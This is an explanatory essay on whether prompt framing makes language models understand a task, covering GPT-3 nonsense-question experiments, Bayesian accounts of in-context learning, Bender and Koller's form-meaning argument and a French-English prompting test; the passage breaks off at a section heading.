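# Does Prompt Framing Make a Language Model Understand a Task?

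## How a prompt steers a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. The prompt is all the text the model is given before it writes anything, including instructions, examples, background and the question itself. Users noticed early that the same model could fail a question under one prompt and handle it under another, and that revising a prompt a few times could produce answers that looked very much like understanding. Whether the answers showed understanding is disputed. An exchange from the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI let outside testers try its model GPT-3, illustrates the dispute, and people were still arguing over it in 2022.

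In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) tested how human the model would seem in conversation. He began each session with OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering, five factual questions marked Q with their answers marked A, and put his own questions after them. GPT-3 answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it said it did. He concluded that the model did not quite know how to call a question nonsense, but that its behaviour could change drastically with a different prompt, since this one contained no nonsense questions.

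Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that everything depended on the text before the conversation, and he wrote a new prelude to demonstrate this. It described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then answered the question about bonks with "yo be real". In Cammarata's view, the model had always been "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do" rather than trying to be right.

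Cammarata had not tried many prompts and may have been lucky. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, therefore tested a longer prompt with thirteen solved questions, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, a mistake that people make too. Five of the seven errors on sensible questions were about things the model could not have known, such as Larry Page's Gmail password. The 29 correct results include a question about hard drives that GPT-3 got right only after Sabeti added examples to the prompt.

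These totals count how often GPT-3 correctly sorted questions into sense and nonsense, not how often its answers were true. It earned a point for treating "Can I walk to Mars?" as a sensible question, even though it answered yes. Sabeti also tried some sensible questions, outside the scored set, that resembled the nonsense examples in his prompt. One of those examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and when he asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to that too. So GPT-3 was separating sense from nonsense at least partly by surface resemblance.

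### Predicting the next token

One operation produced all of these answers. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define language modelling as predicting the next element in a sequence from the context before it. The elements are tokens: common words, or fragments of rarer ones (their example splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den"). From the text so far the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For an answer y of k tokens after a prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

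P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The prompt x stands to the right of the bar in every factor. It is the condition on which each token of the answer depends, and changing it can change the answer even though the program stays exactly as it was.

Sabeti could see this happen because OpenAI's interface displayed the probabilities. Under Cammarata's prompt, the most probable first token after the question about bonks was "yo", at 35.91 percent, followed by "A", at 17.50 percent. Sabeti had set the temperature, which governs how often the software picks a less probable token, to zero, so it always picked the most probable one. When he typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 continued the sentence and wrote that a quoit has two bonks. The prelude had moved some probability from one opening to another, and the rest of the sentence followed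 from the opening, so the old behaviour was still possible.

A prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Training sets these weights (GPT-3 has 175 billion of them), and they stay fixed afterward unless somebody trains the model further. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and ran all their tests without updating its weights. They called what the model does with a task it meets only in the prompt in-context learning. The name is a little unfortunate because it seems to assume that the model learns. The safest reading is that the prompt alone changes how the model handles a task, and that this change disappears with the prompt.

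### What framing covers

Framing means presenting a problem as one kind of task rather than another. A writer can frame a problem by naming the task ("translate this", "find the error"), choosing a format such as a quiz or a table, assigning a role, or giving examples. Cammarata's prelude kept the quiz format, added a role (the brilliant AI), stated a rule and supplied examples, so his result cannot show which of these caused it.

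Cammarata's prompt also changed the task. In Lacker's prompt, every question received a straight answer, and nothing suggested that any other response was acceptable. A person following that example might well have given straight answers too. Cammarata's version allowed the model to refuse and gave it the words to do so. Part of the difference between the two results therefore comes from what the model was asked to do, so not all of it can be attributed to competence. The term prompt sensitivity refers to a narrower and more troubling case, in which the answers vary even though the prompt still asks for the same thing.

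A demonstration is an example that comes with its solution. Brown and colleagues call a prompt zero-shot if it has an instruction but no demonstrations, one-shot if it has one demonstration, and few-shot if it has several. For GPT-3, they typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations in few-shot prompts, as many as would fit in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy was 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with the size of the model. Still, the gain on TriviaQA was modest, and because GPT-3 reached most of its accuracy there without demonstrations, it is unclear what they add.

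Prompts have since changed. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, point out that today's prompts consist mostly of standing instructions from developers, requests from users and earlier turns of conversation, which typically describe a task rather than demonstrate it. Two kinds of further training help models work with such prompts. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out an instruction, whereas a model like the GPT-3 of 2020 continued it like any other text. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. That reasoning joins the text to the right of the bar, so the final answer depends on it as well as on what the user wrote.

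GPT-3 is an old model, so its responses to nonsense are a poor guide to how current systems behave. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models generally accepted nonsense at least half of the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to push back in more than 70 percent of cases. These figures come from BullshitBench, which in its current version tests over 80 models on 100 nonsense questions. Arena suggests that particular training choices explain Claude's lead. Three language models, including a Claude model, grade the answers and agree on roughly 80 percent of outcomes, so the exact margins should be treated with some caution. Progress has also been uneven. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models failed on unanswerable questions. Still, if Arena is right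 about the cause, training can now produce behaviour that required special introductory text in the prompt in 2020.

### The prompt as evidence

One way to think about a prompt's effect is to treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text is under way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this well:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

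The prior odds of two hypotheses are the ratio of their probabilities before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to prompts. The hypotheses are concepts that a model has acquired in training, and a prompt shifts the model's "belief" from one concept to another. "Belief" here is a technical term for a probability and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

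An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that quiz transcripts come in two kinds, a common kind in which the answerer gives every question a straight reply and a rare kind in which the answerer dismisses nonsense questions. The odds of the rare kind are 1 to 100. The prompt contains a nonsense question followed by "yo be real", and such a pair is 50 times as probable in the rare kind as in the common one. The odds of the rare kind therefore rise to 50 to 100, which is a probability of one third. A second demonstration with the same ratio, for a total of two, the number Cammarata used, raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96 percent. If the odds had started at one to a million, the same two demonstrations would have raised them only to 1 to 400. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, because Bayes' rule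 only redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their probabilities in context. A theoretical result supports the Bayesian picture, but it concerns an ideal predictor trained on artificial sequences under specified assumptions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

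Nguyen and colleagues report a more favourable result, but only with reasoning switched on. They treat a task description as setting the prior and demonstrations as the evidence, and measure how many demonstrations a description is worth. In their test, a model sees a few numbers scattered around a hidden average and has to predict the next one. An added sentence states roughly where the average lies. The most specific version of this sentence helps an ideal Bayesian predictor as much as about 35 additional numbers would. With reasoning switched off, none of the five models they could run in this mode gained even a third as much. With reasoning switched on, four of six models predicted nearly as well as the ideal predictor.

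They then added a stated one-in-ten chance that the sentence was wrong. The sentence's value to the ideal predictor dropped from about 35 numbers to 5, and nearly all of what remained came from checking the sentence against the numbers. Of the three models they tested on this with reasoning, two matched the ideal predictor and the third reached about two thirds of its gain. An instruction that may be wrong should therefore come with examples. But these prompts mostly gave the precision and reliability of the description in figures, which ordinary instructions almost never do, so the result does not contradict the finding of Filbry, Melo and Gal. The odds form explains why a few words can switch a model from one behaviour to another, but it remains an idealised account of what the model computes when somebody types an everyday request.

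### What a failed prompt shows

If a few words can change a model's answer, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Gwern, a writer who was experimenting with GPT-3 at the time, tweeted on 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means drawing continuations from the model's probabilities. A good answer under any prompt shows that the weights contain what is needed to produce it, but a bad answer shows only that this prompt, with these settings, did not bring it out, and there are always more prompts to try. Gwern wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and "the failure was mine".

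When asked how a computer hard drive works in Sabeti's test, GPT-3 replied "yo be real". Anyone who saw only that reply would have concluded that the model had no information about hard drives. Sabeti then typed an "A" as the first token, and the model went on to explain that a hard drive stores data using a magnetic field. The information had been available all along, but the original prompt had steered the answer away from it.

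If failed prompts never counted as evidence that a model lacks an ability, it would be impossible to show that a model cannot do something, since a defender could always ask for one more prompt. In practice, when a long and varied search keeps failing, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, though not proof. Successes need care as well. On a question with only two possible answers, random guessing would be right half of the time, and a prompt can give away part of the answer. A success may also show less knowledge than it seems to. A model that gives the right reply under one prompt and an absurd one under the next has the knowledge in some sense, but hardly in the sense in which a person has it.

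Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. There are now three views. On the constrained-generation view, a prompt only narrows the range of likely continuations, so the prelude made "yo be real" a likely reply to an odd-looking question without GPT-3 understanding the task. On the task-recognition view, GPT-3 had already learned in training to tell sense from nonsense, and the prelude indicated that this was the task. On the task-learning view, a model can learn a new rule for turning inputs into outputs from the prompt. We cannot tell from Sabeti's scores which view is right, because a suitable prelude would make the right reply more probable under all three.

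## The view that framing only constrains what is generated

People who hold the constrained-generation view accept that prompts have large effects, but they deny that a better answer shows the model understands the task. The 2020 argument over GPT-3 and nonsense questions started again in 2022, this time with a famous critic and a more careful experiment.

### Hofstadter's questions

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender invented absurd questions for GPT-3. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay Hofstadter wrote for The Economist, includes nine of them with the answers. GPT-3 replied that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into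 an infinite number of parts. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

His explanation was that there are "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. GPT-3 does well when that text contains the answer, and most people ask it only such easy questions. Nobody has written about dropping salt on a galaxy, so GPT-3 produces nonsense when asked about it. The essay is about consciousness and doesn't report the prompt or the settings, but if the model has no concepts, a new prompt cannot bring any out.

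Sensible questions could produce similar answers, which can't be explained as playing along with a silly question. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) quotes Gary Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 answered yes, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards".

On the forum LessWrong, a user called "rictic" replied to Hofstadter with a short prompt, which Willison reproduced in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that actually happened and to say "yo be real" to nonsense ones. Rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, used the default settings and posted the first and only attempt. GPT-3 told the two kinds apart. Rictic also pointed out that Hofstadter's question about the record for walking across the English Channel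 was not complete nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee nearly made the crossing on foot through the tunnel in 2015.

In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) got the same result with two of Hofstadter's questions. When he introduced GPT-3 as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, it gave a date for the bridge's journey and a time for the Channel walk. He then added one sentence saying that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense, and it dismissed both questions. When he also asked for reasons, GPT-3 explained that angels are not physical beings and so cannot take up space on a pin. It called a question about the height of an ant nonsense too, because ants vary in size. This was hardly a mistake, since his prompt had told it to treat questions with no clear answer the same way, but it is unclear what criterion GPT-3 was using.

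### Davis's test

Ernest Davis of New York University suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) predicted that it would answer "yo be real" to unusual questions that are clearly meaningful. He also objected that this reply, which rictic's prompt used, doesn't always mean that a question is nonsense, because people may also give it when nobody would expect them to know the answer or when nobody could want to know it. His own prompt allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He included one demonstration of each, using Hofstadter's question about the pieces of sound in a cloud for the nonsense.

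Davis asked GPT-3 about 25 questions and published them all. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to three meaningful ones, as he had predicted. One was whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets), and another was whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It gave seven actual answers, five of them right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to tell the three categories apart better than chance but was certainly not reliable, and he warned that the sample was very small.

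These results support his suspicion only in part. A tomato on a driver's license is about as unusual as a painting near a hot dog stand, yet GPT-3 treated the question about the tomato as meaningful. It also replied that it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but replied "yo be real" when Davis asked for the name of Amos's pet lobster. A person would draw the same distinction, although the word "lobster" next to the name of a biblical prophet might be enough to trigger the second reply. The three questions that GPT-3 wrongly dismissed come first in Davis's list, right after a demonstration that ends in "yo be real". If he asked them in that order, GPT-3 may just have been repeating the last reply.

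Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know". So it used that reply only when the prompt supplied it and otherwise made something up, which fits the constrained-generation view well.

Sampling settings complicate all these results. Another user tried rictic's prompt and found that GPT-3 dismissed a sensible question about the size of a historical figure's childhood home and stated that Galileo never visited San Marino. Gwern reran the questions with a setting that generates twenty continuations and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. GPT-3 now replied to both that there was no record, but it dismissed a question about whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly before. Gwern blamed bad sampling for much of the original trouble,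 since each poor answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. However, he mistakenly counted 40 as the correct number of chromosomes in a ginkgo cell, which has 24.

### Why announcing nonsense makes the task easier

One reply to rictic defended Hofstadter by arguing that the new prompt had made the task much easier. The argument relies on the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose that without any warning 1 question in 10,000 is nonsense, so the prior odds of nonsense are 1 to 9,999. To become 80 percent confident that a given question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1, a reader needs a likelihood ratio of

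4 ÷ (1/9,999) = 39,996

In other words, the features of the question must be about 40,000 times as probable in nonsense as in a sensible question. Now suppose that somebody announces nonsense, and the prior rises to 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2. The ratio that the reader needs falls to

4 ÷ (1/2) = 8

Both priors are guesses, but any realistic pair would leave a large gap. Someone who knows what a bridge is and how big it is can easily find evidence worth 40,000 to 1 in the question about Egypt. Simple word cues can provide a factor of 8. "Obama" and "prime number" rarely occur in the same sensible question, and neither do "transport" and "Egypt" as verb and object. If each such cue is twice as common in nonsense and the cues are independent, three of them give a factor of 8, while a factor of 40,000 would take sixteen. Such cues could account for Sabeti's 2020 scores, since GPT-3 was only about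 five times as likely to dismiss a nonsense question as a sensible one.

The same argument can be made about programming. A programmer writing software to spot nonsense in a set of almost entirely sensible questions might work for months and still do no better than a program that always guesses "sensible". If the set had equal numbers of sensible and nonsensical questions, hundreds of crude tricks combined by a simple statistical formula might do quite well. On this reasoning, Hofstadter's unannounced questions are the better test of understanding, and rictic's success is rather weak evidence of it.

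The argument conflates the probability that a question is nonsense with the probability that the text goes on to say so. In a quiz where every question gets a straight answer, the second can be tiny even if the first is close to 1. A student who suspects that an exam question makes no sense may still write something, because the teacher seems to expect an answer. Hofstadter's results are therefore compatible with a model that had plenty of evidence that the questions were nonsense but continued the quiz anyway.

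Rictic's prompt raised both probabilities, so it cannot separate them either. A better test would use the same plain prompt throughout and compare how probable a dismissal is after nonsense and after sensible questions. If the probability were 1 in 1,000 after nonsense and 1 in a million after sensible questions, the model would be distinguishing the two very well, though its replies would almost never show it. Hofstadter, Davis and Sejnowski report only the replies.

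After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users reported that it handled nonsense questions without any special prompt. These reports weaken the claim that such models can spot nonsense only when the prompt warns them about it. They aren't decisive, because further training may have made the model more likely to dismiss questions in general, as rictic's prompt did. If so, it would also dismiss sensible questions more often, so a fair test needs both sensible and nonsensical ones. Hofstadter later changed his mind about deep learning, according to *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI*.

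### Form and meaning

Hofstadter's case rests on the failures of one model. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made an argument that would apply to every language model, however well it performed. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. To understand is to retrieve i given e. They also assume that intents concern something outside language. "Open the window!" is about a window in a world that speaker and listener share, but an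 intent can also concern an abstract world, such as a computer's file system.

The next premise is that a language model is, by definition, trained only to predict strings, so it receives only form. The argument depends mostly on the last premise, that data consisting only of form does not contain enough signal to learn how form relates to anything outside it. The conclusion is that a language model cannot learn meaning from any amount of text. In a prompt, the instruction is the expression and the task is the intent. If a model can never get from the instruction to the task, rewording the instruction only replaces one string with another that has different likely continuations.

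Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands. It has never seen anything they talk about, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages, and A is satisfied. But when a bear chases A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller argue that the earlier replies worked only because A supplied the meaning.

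They also tried the bear scenario on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in what amounts to an early experiment in framing. Given only the plea for help, GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a scene in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice. The first of five continuations suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and none of the others was any more helpful. When Crocodile Dundee replaced the survivalist, the advice was to hug the bear and die. The frame made a big difference to the kind of story, but nothing they tried produced usable advice.

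GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and Bender and Koller argued that the problem would defeat "any pure LM". GPT-3, which was also originally trained only to predict text, can do such sums, so they were wrong about what form alone can teach. They could still say that the sum never required understanding. They reason this way about translation, writing that if a model trained on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but it means that no success by a model could count against their argument, and observed behaviour can then do little to support or undermine it.

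One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They say that because people keep producing new intents, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. Sejnowski answers this charge with the example of Go. AlphaGo trained on about 10¹⁰ of the 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and it could play because real games have a structure that it could learn. A system can thus respond well to inputs it wasn't trained on, but the example doesn't show whether a system can infer intents from text in the same way.

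Bender and Koller make two concessions that matter for prompts. The first concerns "tl;dr", which people write before a short summary of a long text, and which researchers had used to make models summarise. Bender and Koller allow that the model may reliably find summaries without understanding the text, or that the cue, once someone declares what it stands for, may give the model more than pure form. They don't choose between these descriptions. Second, they exempt from their argument systems trained on data that specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as reading comprehension tests. Instruction tuning arguably provides such data, which would exempt most current models too.

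### What a prompt really asks

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) comes closest to describing how the constrained-generation view works for an ordinary prompt. Shanahan argues that a user who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question, just as "little star" is a good reply to "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same operation in both cases, although the user sees a historical fact in one and a nursery rhyme in the other.

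This account explains why framing has such large effects. A question run together with its answer may be rare in public text, whereas plays and film scripts are full of exchanges between named speakers. Developers therefore add a hidden introduction before the user's question that presents the text as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI. The text then looks like a script, which makes an answer likely to follow. Shanahan holds that a simple system of this sort has no communicative intent and does not know that its questions come from a person.

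Shanahan treats demonstrations in the same way. Gwern wrote that users write prompts "to teach GPT-3 what one wants", and Shanahan thinks this wording is misleading. In his example, a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack", and the most likely continuation is "cruck". Public text contains many series whose items all follow one pattern, so completing the pattern is often the best prediction. But he also thinks it plausible that a large model acquires a pattern-completion mechanism "with a degree of generality". If that mechanism can apply an unfamiliar rule to new words, his account seems to differ from the task-learning view only in what he is willing to call learning.

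He is less accommodating than Bender and Koller about further training. In his view, prompting a model that developers have trained on people's ratings of its replies amounts to asking which words, among those that users and raters would approve of, are most likely to come next. The result is still a model of the distribution of words, only slightly skewed. He seems to dismiss this training too quickly. Raters approve of a reply partly because it does what somebody asked, so their ratings carry information about intents, which Bender and Koller said was missing from plain text.

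Shanahan is a source for the constrained-generation view but not a full supporter of it, and he has since distanced himself from the strongest reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that he does not endorse the position that these systems are "just" next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He was concerned with when words such as "belief" are appropriate, and he finds them more appropriate as developers add images, web search and other tools, and finally a body that can check whether a pot is full of water.

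The view is still current. In *How to Ask the AI*, a prompting guide for ordinary users, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that models "do not attempt to 'understand' human prompts". They say that a model instead predicts which words are likely to follow and uses patterns from its training to search its stored knowledge as the prompt directs. They offer this as a simple explanation and don't argue for it. The same introduction describes current models as "capable of semantic comprehension", so it is unclear how much understanding they mean to deny.

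### What prediction leaves open

"It only predicts text" describes what a model was trained to do and what it outputs, but not how it arrives at the prediction. A program could complete "three plus five equals" by looking up a stored sentence or by adding, and the output would be the same. If there were too many sums to store, only adding would work. Shanahan considers whether training might produce mechanisms that deserve to be described in terms of knowledge or belief. He replies that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to a world to check its words against.

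That reply is much stronger for beliefs about the world than for tasks. Someone has to look at the pot to know whether it is full, but a reader can work out from the prompt alone that it asks for "cruck". The same is true of reversing a list or correcting a spelling mistake. Shanahan himself says reasoning is harder to settle than belief, because a valid inference is valid whatever its terms refer to. But he still calls what models do here mimicry of well-formed arguments, and says one could fully trust a pure language model's reasoning only after taking it apart and finding a mechanism that follows the logic.

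## The view that framing calls up a task already learned

If training does leave a model with mechanisms for particular tasks, such as translating French or summarising an article, a prompt only needs to make clear which task to perform. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for this task-recognition view in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They held that the examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 find a task it learned in training, which they called task location, rather than teach it anything. They were disputing the title of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which calls language models "few-shot learners".

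Translation was their main case. Ten pairs of French and English sentences are too few to teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar GPT-3 uses to translate an eleventh sentence must already be in its weights. The pairs can do little more than indicate that the user wants a translation and show its format. If so, a prompt that makes this clear in some other way should work about as well without examples.

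### Specifying a task

Reynolds and McDonell describe three ways of telling a model what to do. The most direct is to name the task, with a single word such as "translate" or a longer description such as "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it". A name doesn't explain how to do the task, so it works only if the model can already do it.

A writer can also demonstrate the task with solved examples, which suits tasks that need an unusual format or are hard to describe.

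Finally, a familiar character or situation can stand in for requirements that would take paragraphs to spell out. Reynolds and McDonell call this a memetic proxy. A user could ask directly for thorough, simple explanations and to be told about their mistakes, but the result may be a comic dialogue in which the model always says the user is wrong, in an increasingly exasperated tone. Framing the prompt as a conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same requirements, and the output is more likely to meet them.

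Whichever method a writer chooses, the prompt should rule out unwanted continuations as well as fit the wanted one. Reynolds and McDonell illustrate this with "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3's most common mistake was to write another French sentence, which is reasonable, since French passages usually have more than one. Adding a line break or quotation marks makes a translation more likely, but neither excludes more French. A frame that labels the source line "French:" and ends with "English:" leaves almost no plausible continuation except a translation. A long series of demonstrations has the same effect, because anything but another translation would break the pattern.

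A supporter of the constrained-generation view could give the same advice, since all of it is about narrowing the range of continuations. The two views disagree about what produces the continuation that remains. The label "English:" makes English text likely, but a correct translation also requires something in the weights that relates the two languages.

### The French-English test

Because of limited time and money, Reynolds and McDonell tested their idea only on this task. They used Babbage and the larger Curie, two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts how many words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, and penalises translations that are too short. BLEU is crude, since a good translation that uses different words scores low.

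| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "The masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

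On Curie, the bare "French: / English:" frame with no examples scored 33.3, against 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage the bare frame scored lower than the ten examples (23.5 against 25.1), although the prompt about a masterful translator slightly outscored them. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples was higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained. They couldn't run 64 examples themselves because of restrictions in OpenAI's interface. Their scores for OpenAI's format with one example were also well below the published ones, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its interface or had used settings they didn't know about. Their scores can therefore be fairly compared only with each other, and that comparison can't show that a good frame replaces 64 examples.

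Reynolds and McDonell's best evidence is that adding ten examples to the bare frame raised scores by only 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage. In OpenAI's format, ten examples raised Curie's score by 9.2 points. If the examples taught GPT-3 to translate, they should have helped in both formats. Instead, they helped mainly where the prompt left the task unclear, as we would expect if they only clarified it. Adding a single example to the bare frame made the results worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as the beginning of a continuing story.

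They also noticed that OpenAI's prompt without examples often failed because GPT-3 didn't translate at all, and instead wrote more French or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. They predicted that leaving out such cases would bring the scores for 0 and 64 examples close together, but they didn't do this analysis. It would have been a much more direct test, because an average BLEU score mixes failures to recognise the task with failures to do it well.

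### An average over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put the view in mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. They call such a hidden property of a document a concept. The lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" don't form a normal document, but they share the step from name to nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

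If the concepts are a list of possible tasks t, the formula is

P(output | prompt) = Σₜ P(output | t, prompt) × P(t | prompt)

where Σₜ means adding up over all the tasks. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, since concepts may vary continuously.) The first factor is the probability of the output if the task is t. The second is the probability of t given the prompt. The model's answer is thus an average over tasks, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one.

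A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab has a pair of tasks that suits a worked example, in which people label news sentences either by sentiment or by topic. The numbers here are invented. A prompt contains the sentence "Profits at the paper mill doubled" and a space for a label. Without examples, the probability that the task is sentiment is 0.3, and the probability that it is topic is 0.7. The label "Positive" has probability 0.9 if the task is sentiment and 0.01 if it is topic, so

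P("Positive") = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 ≈ 0.28

Now somebody adds one demonstration, a sentence about falling sales with the label "Negative". Suppose this label has probability 0.8 under sentiment and 0.01 under topic, a likelihood ratio of 80. The odds of sentiment rise from 3 to 7 to about 34 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97, and

P("Positive") ≈ 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.87

One demonstration tripled the probability of the right answer without making the model any better at judging sentiment. The 0.9 measures that ability. Further demonstrations could bring the probability closer to 0.9 but never above it, and an instruction such as "Is this good or bad news?" would work the same way. On the task-learning view, however, demonstrations could raise the 0.9 itself.

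Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the right concept comes to outweigh the others as examples accumulate if each example carries more information about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one then shrinks as e^(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is a negative number that measures how badly the wrong concept fits an average example. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight to less than 1 percent of its original value.

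They also trained small models on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. It did not rise when all the training documents came from a single concept, and in-context learning also failed when the prompts used concepts that were absent from training. The small models also showed two oddities seen in GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, and in some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few, much like Curie's drop with one example. The experiments make it plausible that predicting text can produce task recognition, but they are weak evidence about GPT-3 itself because the small models saw only invented symbol sequences.

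The original theory barely covers instructions. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend it to instructions that training never paired with the intended task. Their example is a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", when the model's coding data links the word to "undo". The misleading word counts against the right task once, while every demonstration adds evidence for that task, so enough demonstrations outweigh the word. If each demonstration comes with its own unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence can grow along with the useful evidence, and more demonstrations may not help. Odd wording should therefore do less harm if the user doesn't vary it. The proof has to assume something about how a model treats wordings it has never seen with a task, which the training data alone can't determine.

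### Why familiar tasks are easier

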